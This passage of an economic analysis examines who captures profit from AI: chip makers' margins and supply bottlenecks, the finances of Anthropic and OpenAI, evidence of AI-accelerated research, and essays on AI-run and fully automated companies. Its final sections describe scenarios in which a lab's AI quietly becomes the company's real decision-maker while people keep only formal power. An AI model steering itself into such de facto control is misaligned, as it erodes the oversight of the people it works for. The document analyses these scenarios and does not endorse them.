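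| | Nvidia (designs chips) | TSMC (manufactures them) | ASML (makes the machines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarterly revenue | $115.8 billion | $46.7 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| Gross profit | $86.7 billion | $31.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Net profit | $65.3 billion | $23.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Market value | $4.04 trillion | $1.86 trillion | About $700 billion |

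The quarterly results come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* and Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Nvidia's market value on 23 November comes from International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Rockets 33% After Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, and TSMC's on 19 November comes from SETN's *全球50大企業洗牌* (2026). ASML's market value comes from Constantin's *Nvidia hits its first record since May, within $300B of $6T* (2026) and dates from early October, before November's fall in share prices.

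Nvidia made 69% of the three companies' combined gross profit, TSMC 25% and ASML 6%. These shares only roughly show who profits from AI, because TSMC and ASML also serve other markets. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

### Why new rivals matter more than lower costs

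Suppose a chip costs $500 million to design and sells a million copies at $30,000 each. Design adds $500 to the cost of each chip, under 2% of the price. At a gross margin of 75%, parts and manufacturing cost $7,500, which leaves the seller $22,500 for design, other overheads and profit. If AI made the design free and the seller passed on the whole saving, each chip would be $500 cheaper, whereas it would be $15,000 cheaper if competition halved the price.

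Nvidia's real figures are similar. The company expects operating expenses of about $11 billion this quarter, on revenue of $130 billion. Those expenses include sales and administration as well as research, so even if AI did all of that work for free, Nvidia would save only about 8.5% of its revenue.

Cheap design makes a much bigger difference to a small rival than to Nvidia. Suppose a startup can make a comparable chip for $10,000 and sell it for $20,000. If it spends $500 million on the design, including $30 million on masks, it has to sell 50,000 chips to break even. If AI cuts the design cost to $10 million plus the same $30 million for masks, it has to sell only 4,000. Far more companies could afford to try, and each one that succeeded would put pressure on Nvidia's price.

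### Which of Nvidia's defences AI could copy

A rival with an excellent chip would still need software to run on it. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades on CUDA, its platform for programming its chips, and most AI developers know it well. Epoch AI (2026) notes that the software used to run a model can change its speed more than tenfold on identical hardware. Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese lab DeepSeek train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's.

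Software is probably the Nvidia defence that AI could copy most easily, since a program can be tested quickly for correctness and speed. OpenAI's models have already written faster kernels for Jalapeño than its experts did. DeepSeek is now moving its software from CUDA to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But much of CUDA's quality comes from leading AI labs that push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose problems, so a new chip needs demanding users as well as good programmers. A lab that designs its own chips has both, and it only has to support its own models.

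Nvidia also sells whole racks of connected chips, because a large model needs many chips working together. In its current racks, 72 chips can all send data to one another at full speed, about nine times as fast as to chips outside the rack. AI could help a rival design such a network, which engineers can simulate before they build it. Manufacturing is harder to speed up, and Epoch AI points out that even Nvidia had trouble making its 72-chip racks.

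AI can't copy the supplies Nvidia has reserved. By late October, Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. At its latest rate of spending on production, that would last more than three years, although Nvidia expects to grow fast enough to use most of it by early 2029. The latest increase came mainly from long-term deals for memory. A startup with a better chip would have to convince suppliers it could sell all the chips it ordered, and find lenders to cover the cost if it couldn't.

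Nvidia's position also depends on its relationships with suppliers and customers. When Jensen Huang resigned, investors worried that Nvidia would no longer get such favourable terms from its suppliers, International Business Times reports. Nvidia also supports customers financially, including with $105 billion of credit support for a data centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI, which is designing a competing chip.

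The reservations could become a burden, though. If AI-designed rivals took Nvidia's customers, it would still have to pay for the parts.

### Where the profit would go

Even if rivals matched Nvidia's chips, buyers might not get them any cheaper. Suppose there are enough parts for a million chips a year, and buyers will take all of them at $30,000 each. A designer with no rivals pays $7,500 for each set of parts and keeps $22,500. Now suppose AI lets ten companies design equally good chips. Together they can still make only a million, so the price stays near $30,000. But the companies bid against one another for parts until a set costs nearly $30,000, and most of the profit goes to the foundry and the memory makers. If parts were plentiful, the ten companies would undercut one another, and buyers would pay less.

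This is why profit tends to move towards whatever stays scarce. Real suppliers sign long contracts instead of holding auctions, so the shift is slower than in the example, but there are signs of it. TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.5% to 66.4% in a year, and ASML's from 51.6% to 57.5%. Samsung, which makes memory among other things, forecast that its quarterly operating profit would rise by more than 780%, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

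Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% this quarter because it is paying more for components while keeping to prices already agreed with customers. On $130 billion of revenue, the drop amounts to about $4 billion. The loss is fairly small so far, and Nvidia plans to recover some of it by raising prices.

Share prices also suggest that investors trust TSMC's and ASML's profits more than Nvidia's. At the values in the table, Nvidia is worth about 15 times its annualized profit for the latest quarter, TSMC about 20 times and ASML more than 30 times. Some of this gap reflects the scandal around Huang and the different dates of the figures.

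ASML is an example of a bottleneck that is slow to expand. It shipped 44 of its standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines in 2025 and plans to ship about 65 in 2026, at an average price of roughly $270 million. Its plans imply about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML (2026) still expects demand to exceed its planned output in both years, and some customers want to order for 2030. TSMC spent $40.6 billion on factories and equipment in the first nine months of 2026 and has about 20 factories under construction, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

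Scarcity alone doesn't guarantee a high price. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines but the lowest margin of the three companies. It depends on a handful of large customers that it wants to keep for decades. It has only recently agreed on prices closer to what the machines are worth to those customers, and the full effect won't appear until 2028.

Advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, is scarce in much the same way. Nvidia has added packaging suppliers and may offer some of its suppliers prepayments to help them expand.

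A shortage of electricity, by contrast, makes good chip design more valuable. A data centre with a fixed power supply earns more if its chips do more work per watt, so its owner will pay extra for efficient ones. In an opinion piece, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short by 2028. If that is roughly right, the company with the most efficient chip could keep a large profit margin, whether people or AI designed the chip.

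### Huawei has designers but lacks memory and factories

Huawei is a good test of how far chip design can go without the best manufacturing. It designs its own AI chips, but American export controls keep it from using TSMC's factories or buying the best foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its 2026 output will provide as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, while Nvidia's will equal about 23 million.

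Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's. If AI doubled the computing power of every Huawei chip without using more silicon or memory, the figure would rise to about 8%. Huawei would need a 26-fold improvement to match Nvidia, whereas AI has so far improved AMD's circuits by 14% at best.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside the processor, is the tightest limit. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use a Chinese-made version. The rest rely on foreign stockpiles, smuggling or slower memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, but only a fifth of the output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

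Epoch AI also worked out what would happen if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory of this type, and split the resulting gap into two parts.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's lead in total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The only part of Nvidia's lead over Huawei that better design can directly reduce is its lead in computing power per gigabyte. Some of that comes from TSMC's process, which fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. Even if better design closed the whole per-gigabyte gap, Huawei would still produce only about one eleventh as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

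Huawei's engineers have nevertheless found ways around the shortage. One version of the new Ascend 950 processes users' prompts, which depends less on memory speed, so it can use cheaper, slower memory. That leaves the scarce fast memory for a second version that generates the answers. Huawei also connects 384 chips in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's racks. At likely prices of $20,000 for the second version and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

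The workarounds use more energy. Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply would get only 40% as much computing, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

An American startup with AI designers would be better placed than Huawei because it could legally buy from TSMC. It would still have to wait behind customers that had reserved capacity years earlier. A superintelligent designer might also find a chip architecture that needed far less memory, but Nvidia would adopt it too unless the designer's owner could keep it secret.

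### Customers that design their own chips

Nvidia's largest customers are more dangerous rivals. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already design AI chips for their own data centres. OpenAI has a custom chip called Jalapeño. Anthropic is hiring people to take custom chips for Claude from architecture to production, Huxiu reports. These companies have money, access to TSMC and a guaranteed buyer, since they use the chips themselves.

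Cloud companies that design their own chips don't need to match Nvidia's performance, because they avoid paying its margin. Suppose a cloud company needs 500,000 of Nvidia's $30,000 chips, at a total cost of $15 billion. It could instead design a weaker chip for $500 million and make 750,000 of them at $10,000 each to do the same work, for a total of $8 billion. Free design would save it another $500 million but wouldn't change the decision.

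A company that needs only 20,000 chips would pay Nvidia $600 million. Making 30,000 weaker chips of its own would cost $300 million, plus $500 million for the design, or $800 million in total. If AI made design cheap but masks stayed at full price, the total could fall to $340 million. Cheap design would matter most to the many medium-sized buyers that can't currently justify a chip of their own. But they would need 50% more chips than if they bought from Nvidia, along with the memory, factory capacity and electricity to make and run them.

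Chips designed by Nvidia's customers haven't visibly hurt its business yet. Nvidia had 81% of data-centre chip revenue, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in February in *How Nvidia became the first $5 trillion company, in 4 charts* (de Acosta and Liu, 2026). In the latest quarter, its sales to the largest cloud companies were 71% higher than a year earlier. Sales to other data-centre customers grew by 195%, so the largest cloud companies' share fell from about 69% to 56%. Their own chips may explain some of that slower growth, but a supplier losing customers wouldn't normally sell them 71% more. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, avoided a direct answer when asked whether the company would accept lower margins to compete with custom chips.

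### Startups that sell AI-made designs

Several startups hope to design chips for companies that don't have their own chip teams. Members of Google's AlphaChip team founded the most valuable one, Ricursive. When it raised $300 million in January 2026, investors valued it at $4 billion, about a thousandth of Nvidia's value. An investor could justify that valuation by giving Ricursive a 1% chance of becoming a tenth as valuable as Nvidia, so it doesn't show that investors expect Nvidia to fall.

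Cognichip sells AI models and software that write RTL, verify it and improve its power, performance and area. Its chief product officer claimed that this can reduce design work from months to days, in an interview reported in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. Cognichip trained its models on more than ten million examples that it designed or generated itself. Real designs are hard to get because chip companies keep them secret.

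Huxiu considers this lack of data a serious obstacle for startups that deliver finished chips or designs, since chip companies see them as competitors and are reluctant to share anything. Startups that sell tools to existing design teams have an easier start. One of them, ChipAgents, says more than 120 semiconductor companies use its product. Experts cited by Huxiu say one large customer pays it $5 million a year plus a usage fee that could reach about $20 million, roughly what that customer spends with a major EDA supplier. Expert design may therefore become much cheaper, but whoever sells the AI will try to keep part of the saving. No seller is likely to keep most of it, because several startups, the EDA companies and OpenAI are all competing.

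### Could AI speed up manufacturing too?

If AI could also expand factories quickly, the scarce parts would not stay scarce. The most promising target is yield, the share of chips that work. Heffernan cites an estimate that SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, gets a yield of only 26% on its 7-nanometre process, against 90% at TSMC. Finding the causes of defects mostly means analysing measurements, which AI should be good at. If AI doubled SMIC's yield, the same machines would produce twice as many working chips, while TSMC could gain at most 11% by going from 90% to 100%. So AI could help the weaker manufacturers most, if they had access to equally good models.

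A wafer spends months in the factory, so engineers may wait a long time to see whether a change worked. Better thinking could reduce the number of experiments they need, but each would still take time. ASML depends on specialised suppliers, such as Zeiss for its mirrors, which would have to expand too.

There is little evidence so far that AI is speeding up production. In 2025 ASML said a partnership with the French AI lab Mistral would let it build AI into all its products and make them more productive, according to TipRanks' *ASML reports Q3 EPS EUR 5.49 vs. EUR 5.28 last year*. This was an aim, and ASML has a financial interest in promoting it because it owns part of Mistral. The EUV machine ASML plans to introduce in early 2027 will process about 13% more wafers per hour than the current one, but the company was making similar gains long before language models existed.

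### Why Nvidia might gain

Nvidia can use the same design tools as its rivals, and it was an early user. Its ChipNeMo project built a language model that answered engineers' questions, wrote scripts and summarised bugs. Nvidia can also train better models on its decades of private designs and test results, which startups lack.

Nvidia's size makes each improvement more valuable. If AI made its chips 5% better, the gain on 5.9 million chips would be like having 295,000 more to sell, worth about $9 billion at $30,000 each. The same improvement would be worth $30 million to a startup that sells 20,000 chips, so Nvidia can afford to spend far more on running the best design AI. Nvidia is also in the best position to produce a better design in large numbers, because it has already reserved so much memory and factory capacity.

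If anyone can rent an excellent AI chip designer, Nvidia's human engineers give it less of an advantage. AMD, which already uses OpenAI's model to improve its chips, passed $1 trillion in market value in September, according to TechSpot's *AMD just joined the $1 trillion club, beating Intel to the milestone* (2026).

For the next two years, shortages will probably protect Nvidia even from rivals with equally good designs. Nvidia forecasts revenue growth of about 75% in its next fiscal year. But unless it signs new contracts, all but $26 billion of its reserved supply will run out by early 2029. By then ASML may be making two and a half times as many EUV machines a year as it did in 2025. If parts became plentiful while expert design was cheap, Nvidia would find it very hard to keep a 75% margin.

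## AI labs as candidates for economic dominance

Any company that came to own a superintelligence would probably be an AI lab. Outsiders know the most about the finances of two labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind is a close rival, but its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish separate accounts for it. Anthropic had to disclose its accounts in an S-1, the prospectus that American regulators require, before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from leaks and investor presentations.

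| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest annualized revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| The same as a share of US output | 0.27% | 0.16% |
| Valuation | $1.8 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

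The quarterly results come from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The annualized figures come from Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI's valuation comes from Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Anthropic's valuation is from its first day of trading and includes shares it has promised but not yet issued. Without those shares, the company was worth $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

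Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, which is extraordinary for a company of its size. But the two labs' combined sales equal less than half a percent of US output, and Anthropic would have to grow nearly 190-fold to take in half of the country's income.

The sales figures also overstate what the labs themselves produce. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on) and related infrastructure in the third quarter. Since it rents most of its compute, its own contribution to output was probably around $7 billion or less, under 0.1% of the US total. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic also counts the full price of sales made through Amazon, Microsoft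 and Google as revenue, including the part those companies keep. Some of its lead over OpenAI may therefore be due to this accounting method.

Anthropic is close to breaking even. Its operating loss included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations, and it had to pay extra to rent compute at short notice. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly because investors' rights to convert loans into shares became more valuable. OpenAI's losses are more serious, since it lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, while its revenue triples to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

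Both labs are betting on growth. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute, with only $70 billion due in the next 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The total is about 11 years of revenue at October's rate. Some of the money will go to SpaceX, a competitor that develops the Grok models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December. That is close to half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in October.

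### The loop between revenue and research

The case for one lab pulling away from the rest relies on what Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls a flywheel. A better model brings in revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the lab uses that compute and the model itself to build a still better model. Todd found that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year, but its 47% growth in the third quarter is equivalent to less than fivefold a year.

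Anthropic tells investors that it uses each version of Claude to help build the next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers this the company's core business plan and notes Anthropic's warning that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

A loop like this speeds up every lab that has one, but it doesn't necessarily widen the gap between them. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by three quarters every year, and all labs discover them at about the same time. A lab with half the leader's compute will then reach the leader's level six months later, and it will stay six months behind if neither lab adds compute. For the gap to grow, the leader has to increase its share of compute or keep its algorithms secret.

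The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

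Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Most of the tasks had clear answers, whereas the results of many management decisions are hard to verify. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found an earlier speed-up that coincided with the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

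Anthropic's employees feel a much larger effect. Those using its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. They may be exaggerating, but the two figures could both be right. If AI made 55% of the work of improving a model 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast:

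1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) ≈ 2.0

Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the speed-up would be only about 2.2 times. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a related argument that a large increase in code doesn't bring an equal increase in research, although some colleagues disagree. To go much faster, a lab would need AI to take over more of the remaining work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

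*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

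Eight tasks are too few to extrapolate much from, but the best expert attempt on each is a demanding comparison. The result also matters commercially, because a lab that gets 2.3 times as much from its experiments needs less of its scarcest input for the same results.

Models have been worse at judging ideas before anyone tries them. Anthropic built a separate benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The models had to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred, and did worse than human researchers, who agreed with the benchmark 77% of the time. However, unlike the models, the experts behind the benchmark could discuss their ratings with one another.

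In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed the most to recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time. A modern chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that would cost around $80 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter.

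If that is roughly right, many companies could afford to train a leading model once they knew how. Most of the compute must go to serving customers and running experiments to find out what works. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies can also hold on to data centres more easily than discoveries, which can spread when researchers change jobs or publish.

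This explains why Anthropic was reluctant to let METR publish the causes of its speed-up. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

METR examined only Anthropic, so its finding doesn't show that the company is pulling ahead of its rivals. Suppose a rival is six months behind at the old pace. If both labs double their speed, the rival will be only three months behind. If only Anthropic does, the gap after a year will equal 18 months of progress at the old pace. OpenAI also uses its models for research, which makes the first case more likely.

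### What a lab can keep

A lab can profit only from what its model does better than the alternatives. Suppose the best model does work worth $100 to a customer. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, does work worth $90 and costs $5 to run. The customer gains $85 from the open-weight model, so it will pay at most $15 for the best one. If the best model also costs the lab $5 to run, the lab earns $10 on work worth $100. The lab loses that profit if its lead disappears.

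Todd argues that competition from open models is likely to keep the price of AI below its value. Some developers also train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. Distillation brings the stronger model's owner some revenue but helps its competitors catch up, and Anthropic has been trying to restrict it.

Prices are already under pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have without them. OpenAI has also cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts are possible.

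The market leader has changed before. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, when Anthropic had 32% and Google 20%. The latest changes took only months. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's third quarter was slower partly because several of its models were unpopular while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 in late September and added $10 billion of annualized revenue in October. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed flat from the end of September to the end of November.

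Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and could leave. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, considered the shares too expensive partly because so little is known about the company's defences against competitors (quoted in Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026).

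So far, though, customers are staying and spending more. Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier, based on the retention figure in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. More than half of its large customers now use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30% in late 2025. A company that has built its daily work around several of a lab's products will find it harder to switch. But rapid spending growth can hide a weak position, because a lab can lose market share while its sales increase.

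Innovators have historically kept very little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that they kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations in the United States between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity growth with prices and profits, since profits rise if innovators keep most of the gain, and prices fall relative to wages if competition passes it on. He concluded that innovators kept around 7% at first, and that this share shrank by about a fifth each year, falling below 1% after ten years.

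If AI doubled US output, it would add about $30 trillion a year. If the innovators kept 2.2% of that gain, they would earn roughly $660 billion a year, which is two and a half times Nvidia's current annualized profit but only about 1% of the doubled economy's output. They would have to keep the entire gain to earn half of that output.

Nordhaus's figure is a reasonable guide while several labs stay within months of one another. The constant price cuts and changes of leader are consistent with labs keeping only a small part of the value. But the figure is an average over the whole economy, and some innovators kept much more. Labs also have an advantage that most inventors lacked, because customers can use a model for years without seeing how it works.

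The figure would be least useful if AI did most of the economy's work. Nordhaus measured only the profit from innovation above the normal return on capital. A lab that owned the data centres and robots doing that work could earn an enormous income even at a normal rate of return. But it would first have to pay for them, and investors who financed rival data centres would earn the same return.

### Selling the AI or competing with it

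A lab with the best AI manager could sell it to every company, or keep it and compete with them. Selling could earn more. For example, in an industry with annual sales of $100 billion, the lab's model might cut costs by 20% of sales, while a rival's model that anyone can buy might cut them by 15%. If the lab sold its model to the whole industry, its customers would save an extra $5 billion a year, which is the most they would pay for the better model. If the lab kept the model and won a fifth of the market, its cost advantage would earn it $1 billion a year.

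In practice, a lab can't charge the full $5 billion, because it doesn't know what its model is worth to each company. If it could collect 20% of the extra savings, it would make $1 billion either way. Competing therefore pays when the lab could win a larger share of the market than the share of its customers' gains it could collect in fees. This comparison excludes the cost of entering the industry, which can be high. An airline run by a superintelligence, for example, would still need aircraft and landing slots.

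When an industry needs many factories, licences or local staff, a lab usually does better by selling AI to all the companies in it than by competing with them, because those companies already have these things. Competing might also make customers in other industries worry that the lab would enter their markets next.

Keeping the model makes more sense if:

- Its value depends on others not having it. An accurate forecast of a share price is worth a fortune to one investment fund, but very little once every fund has it.
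- Customers could use it to build a competitor, for example through distillation.
- Entering the market takes little besides intelligence and compute, as in much of the software industry.
- The lab is so far ahead that it could win most of the market.

AI research meets the first three conditions, and it is the clearest case of labs using their best models themselves. METR found that Anthropic's staff were working with unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. Safety testing takes time, so this doesn't prove that the company was holding them back for commercial reasons. But even a delay of a few months gives a lab's researchers better tools than its competitors can buy.

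Outside research, the labs mostly sell to other companies rather than compete with them. OpenAI designs its own chip, but it has also improved AMD's chip designs and is developing a model with Synopsys. It has also launched a product for investment banking and equity research that prepares financial models and research notes for banks. This product doesn't compete with the banks, although it may take business from the software companies that supply them.

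AI labs compete with their customers most clearly in programming. Companies such as Cursor buy Claude for their coding tools, while Anthropic sells its own, Claude Code. Software meets the third condition well, since a model that writes code needs no factory. Programming tools may therefore be an early sign of what will happen in other software markets, but they are a weaker guide to what will happen to airlines or hospitals.

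A lab could also gain market power through acquisitions. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* speculates that Anthropic might acquire software companies, build Claude into their products and block other models. This would make it harder for customers to switch and give Anthropic more market power than the quality of its model alone would.

The cloud companies have a similar choice, since they provide Anthropic's compute, sell its models and develop their own. According to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record*, Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic's outstanding shares and Google about 13%. If Anthropic came to dominate, more than a quarter of its shareholders' gains would go to Amazon and Google, unless they sold their shares or Anthropic issued many more.

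### Whether the labs' own AIs will run them

An AI lab could itself become an AI-run company, without entering another industry. *A model of the final phase*, an essay from early 2025, proposes that the leading models will gradually take over management and decision-making inside the companies that own them. It suggests thinking of each lab as if its AI were already the chief executive. The change would need no announcement, because executives would ask the model for advice more and more often until they were approving nearly everything it recommended.

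A commenter on the essay wrote that, for the job, AI still lacked persuasiveness, the ability to pursue long-term plans without forgetting or losing its way, and perhaps experience with particular people, though the commenter thought its persuasiveness was already at human level. Long-term planning has proved harder, and Luna forgot its own staff handbook within weeks.

AI already does a large part of the labs' work. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that it also runs experiments, produces training data and automates safety audits. In April, the value of the company's internal use of Claude overtook its monthly spending on staff. That comparison overstates Claude's value relative to staff costs, because it values the usage at customer prices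 and leaves out stock, which is a large part of many employees' pay.

Writing most of the code is also different from deciding what to build. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working independently, although METR saw signs that this may soon change. McCandlish summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. That would give Claude a lot of influence over the company's strategy, since research is most of what a lab manages. But the forecast assumes that recent trends continue, and leading research doesn't include negotiating with governments, suppliers and investors.

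People hold all the formal power at Anthropic. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. Claude could become the real manager without any change to these arrangements. It would make the decisions while the founders kept their votes and the shareholders their profits.

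Outsiders would struggle to tell when that had happened. A lab could measure it by recording how often executives reject the model's advice and how those decisions turn out. If executives were usually wrong to reject the advice, competition would push them to do it less, especially if executives at rival labs had already stopped overruling their models.

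## The fully automated company

In a fully automated company, AI would do the employees' work as well as make the executives' decisions. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, describes such a company in detail in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He assumes that AI can do almost anything a person can, and argues that most forecasts leave out its main advantage, which is that a company can copy it. He is 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such companies will work.

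Skilled people are scarce partly because training them takes decades. Once a company had an AI as good as Google's best engineer, each additional copy would cost only the computing power to run it. The company could afford to train the AI far more thoroughly than any person, since it would spread the cost over all the copies. The company could also copy whole teams that work well together.

Patel expects copying to change management even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee about 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports from below. In the company Patel imagines, copies of one AI executive would replace all 30,000 middle managers and follow a single plan. A central version, which he calls "mega-Sundar", would absorb what every copy learned from customers and engineers. It would also produce distilled copies (smaller models that each specialise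 in one job) and later merge their experience back into itself.

Patel cites Tesla as an early example of such merging, since it improves its driving software with records from millions of cars. Merging the experience of thousands of managers would be harder, because a product launch may take years to judge, while a driving record shows within seconds whether the car stayed in its lane.

He suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for mega-Sundar, which could then simulate thousands of strategies before choosing one. Google's parent company made about that much profit in 2024, so the planning would have to double that profit to pay for itself. The simulations would also be only as accurate as their assumptions about how customers and regulators react.

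Patel borrows his last argument from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why outstanding companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. A company made of software could start a hundred subsidiaries with its know-how intact and give more money to the ones that did best.

A fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Looking back from 2041*, imagines a more gradual change. Companies first automate separate tasks, and later the job of deciding which tasks to automate. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032, but they are mostly gimmicks, and their human boards do much of the managing. Within a few years, many companies have a human board and some human employees but almost no human managers. By 2041 nearly every country still requires human directors, but many directors leave much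 of their work to AI.

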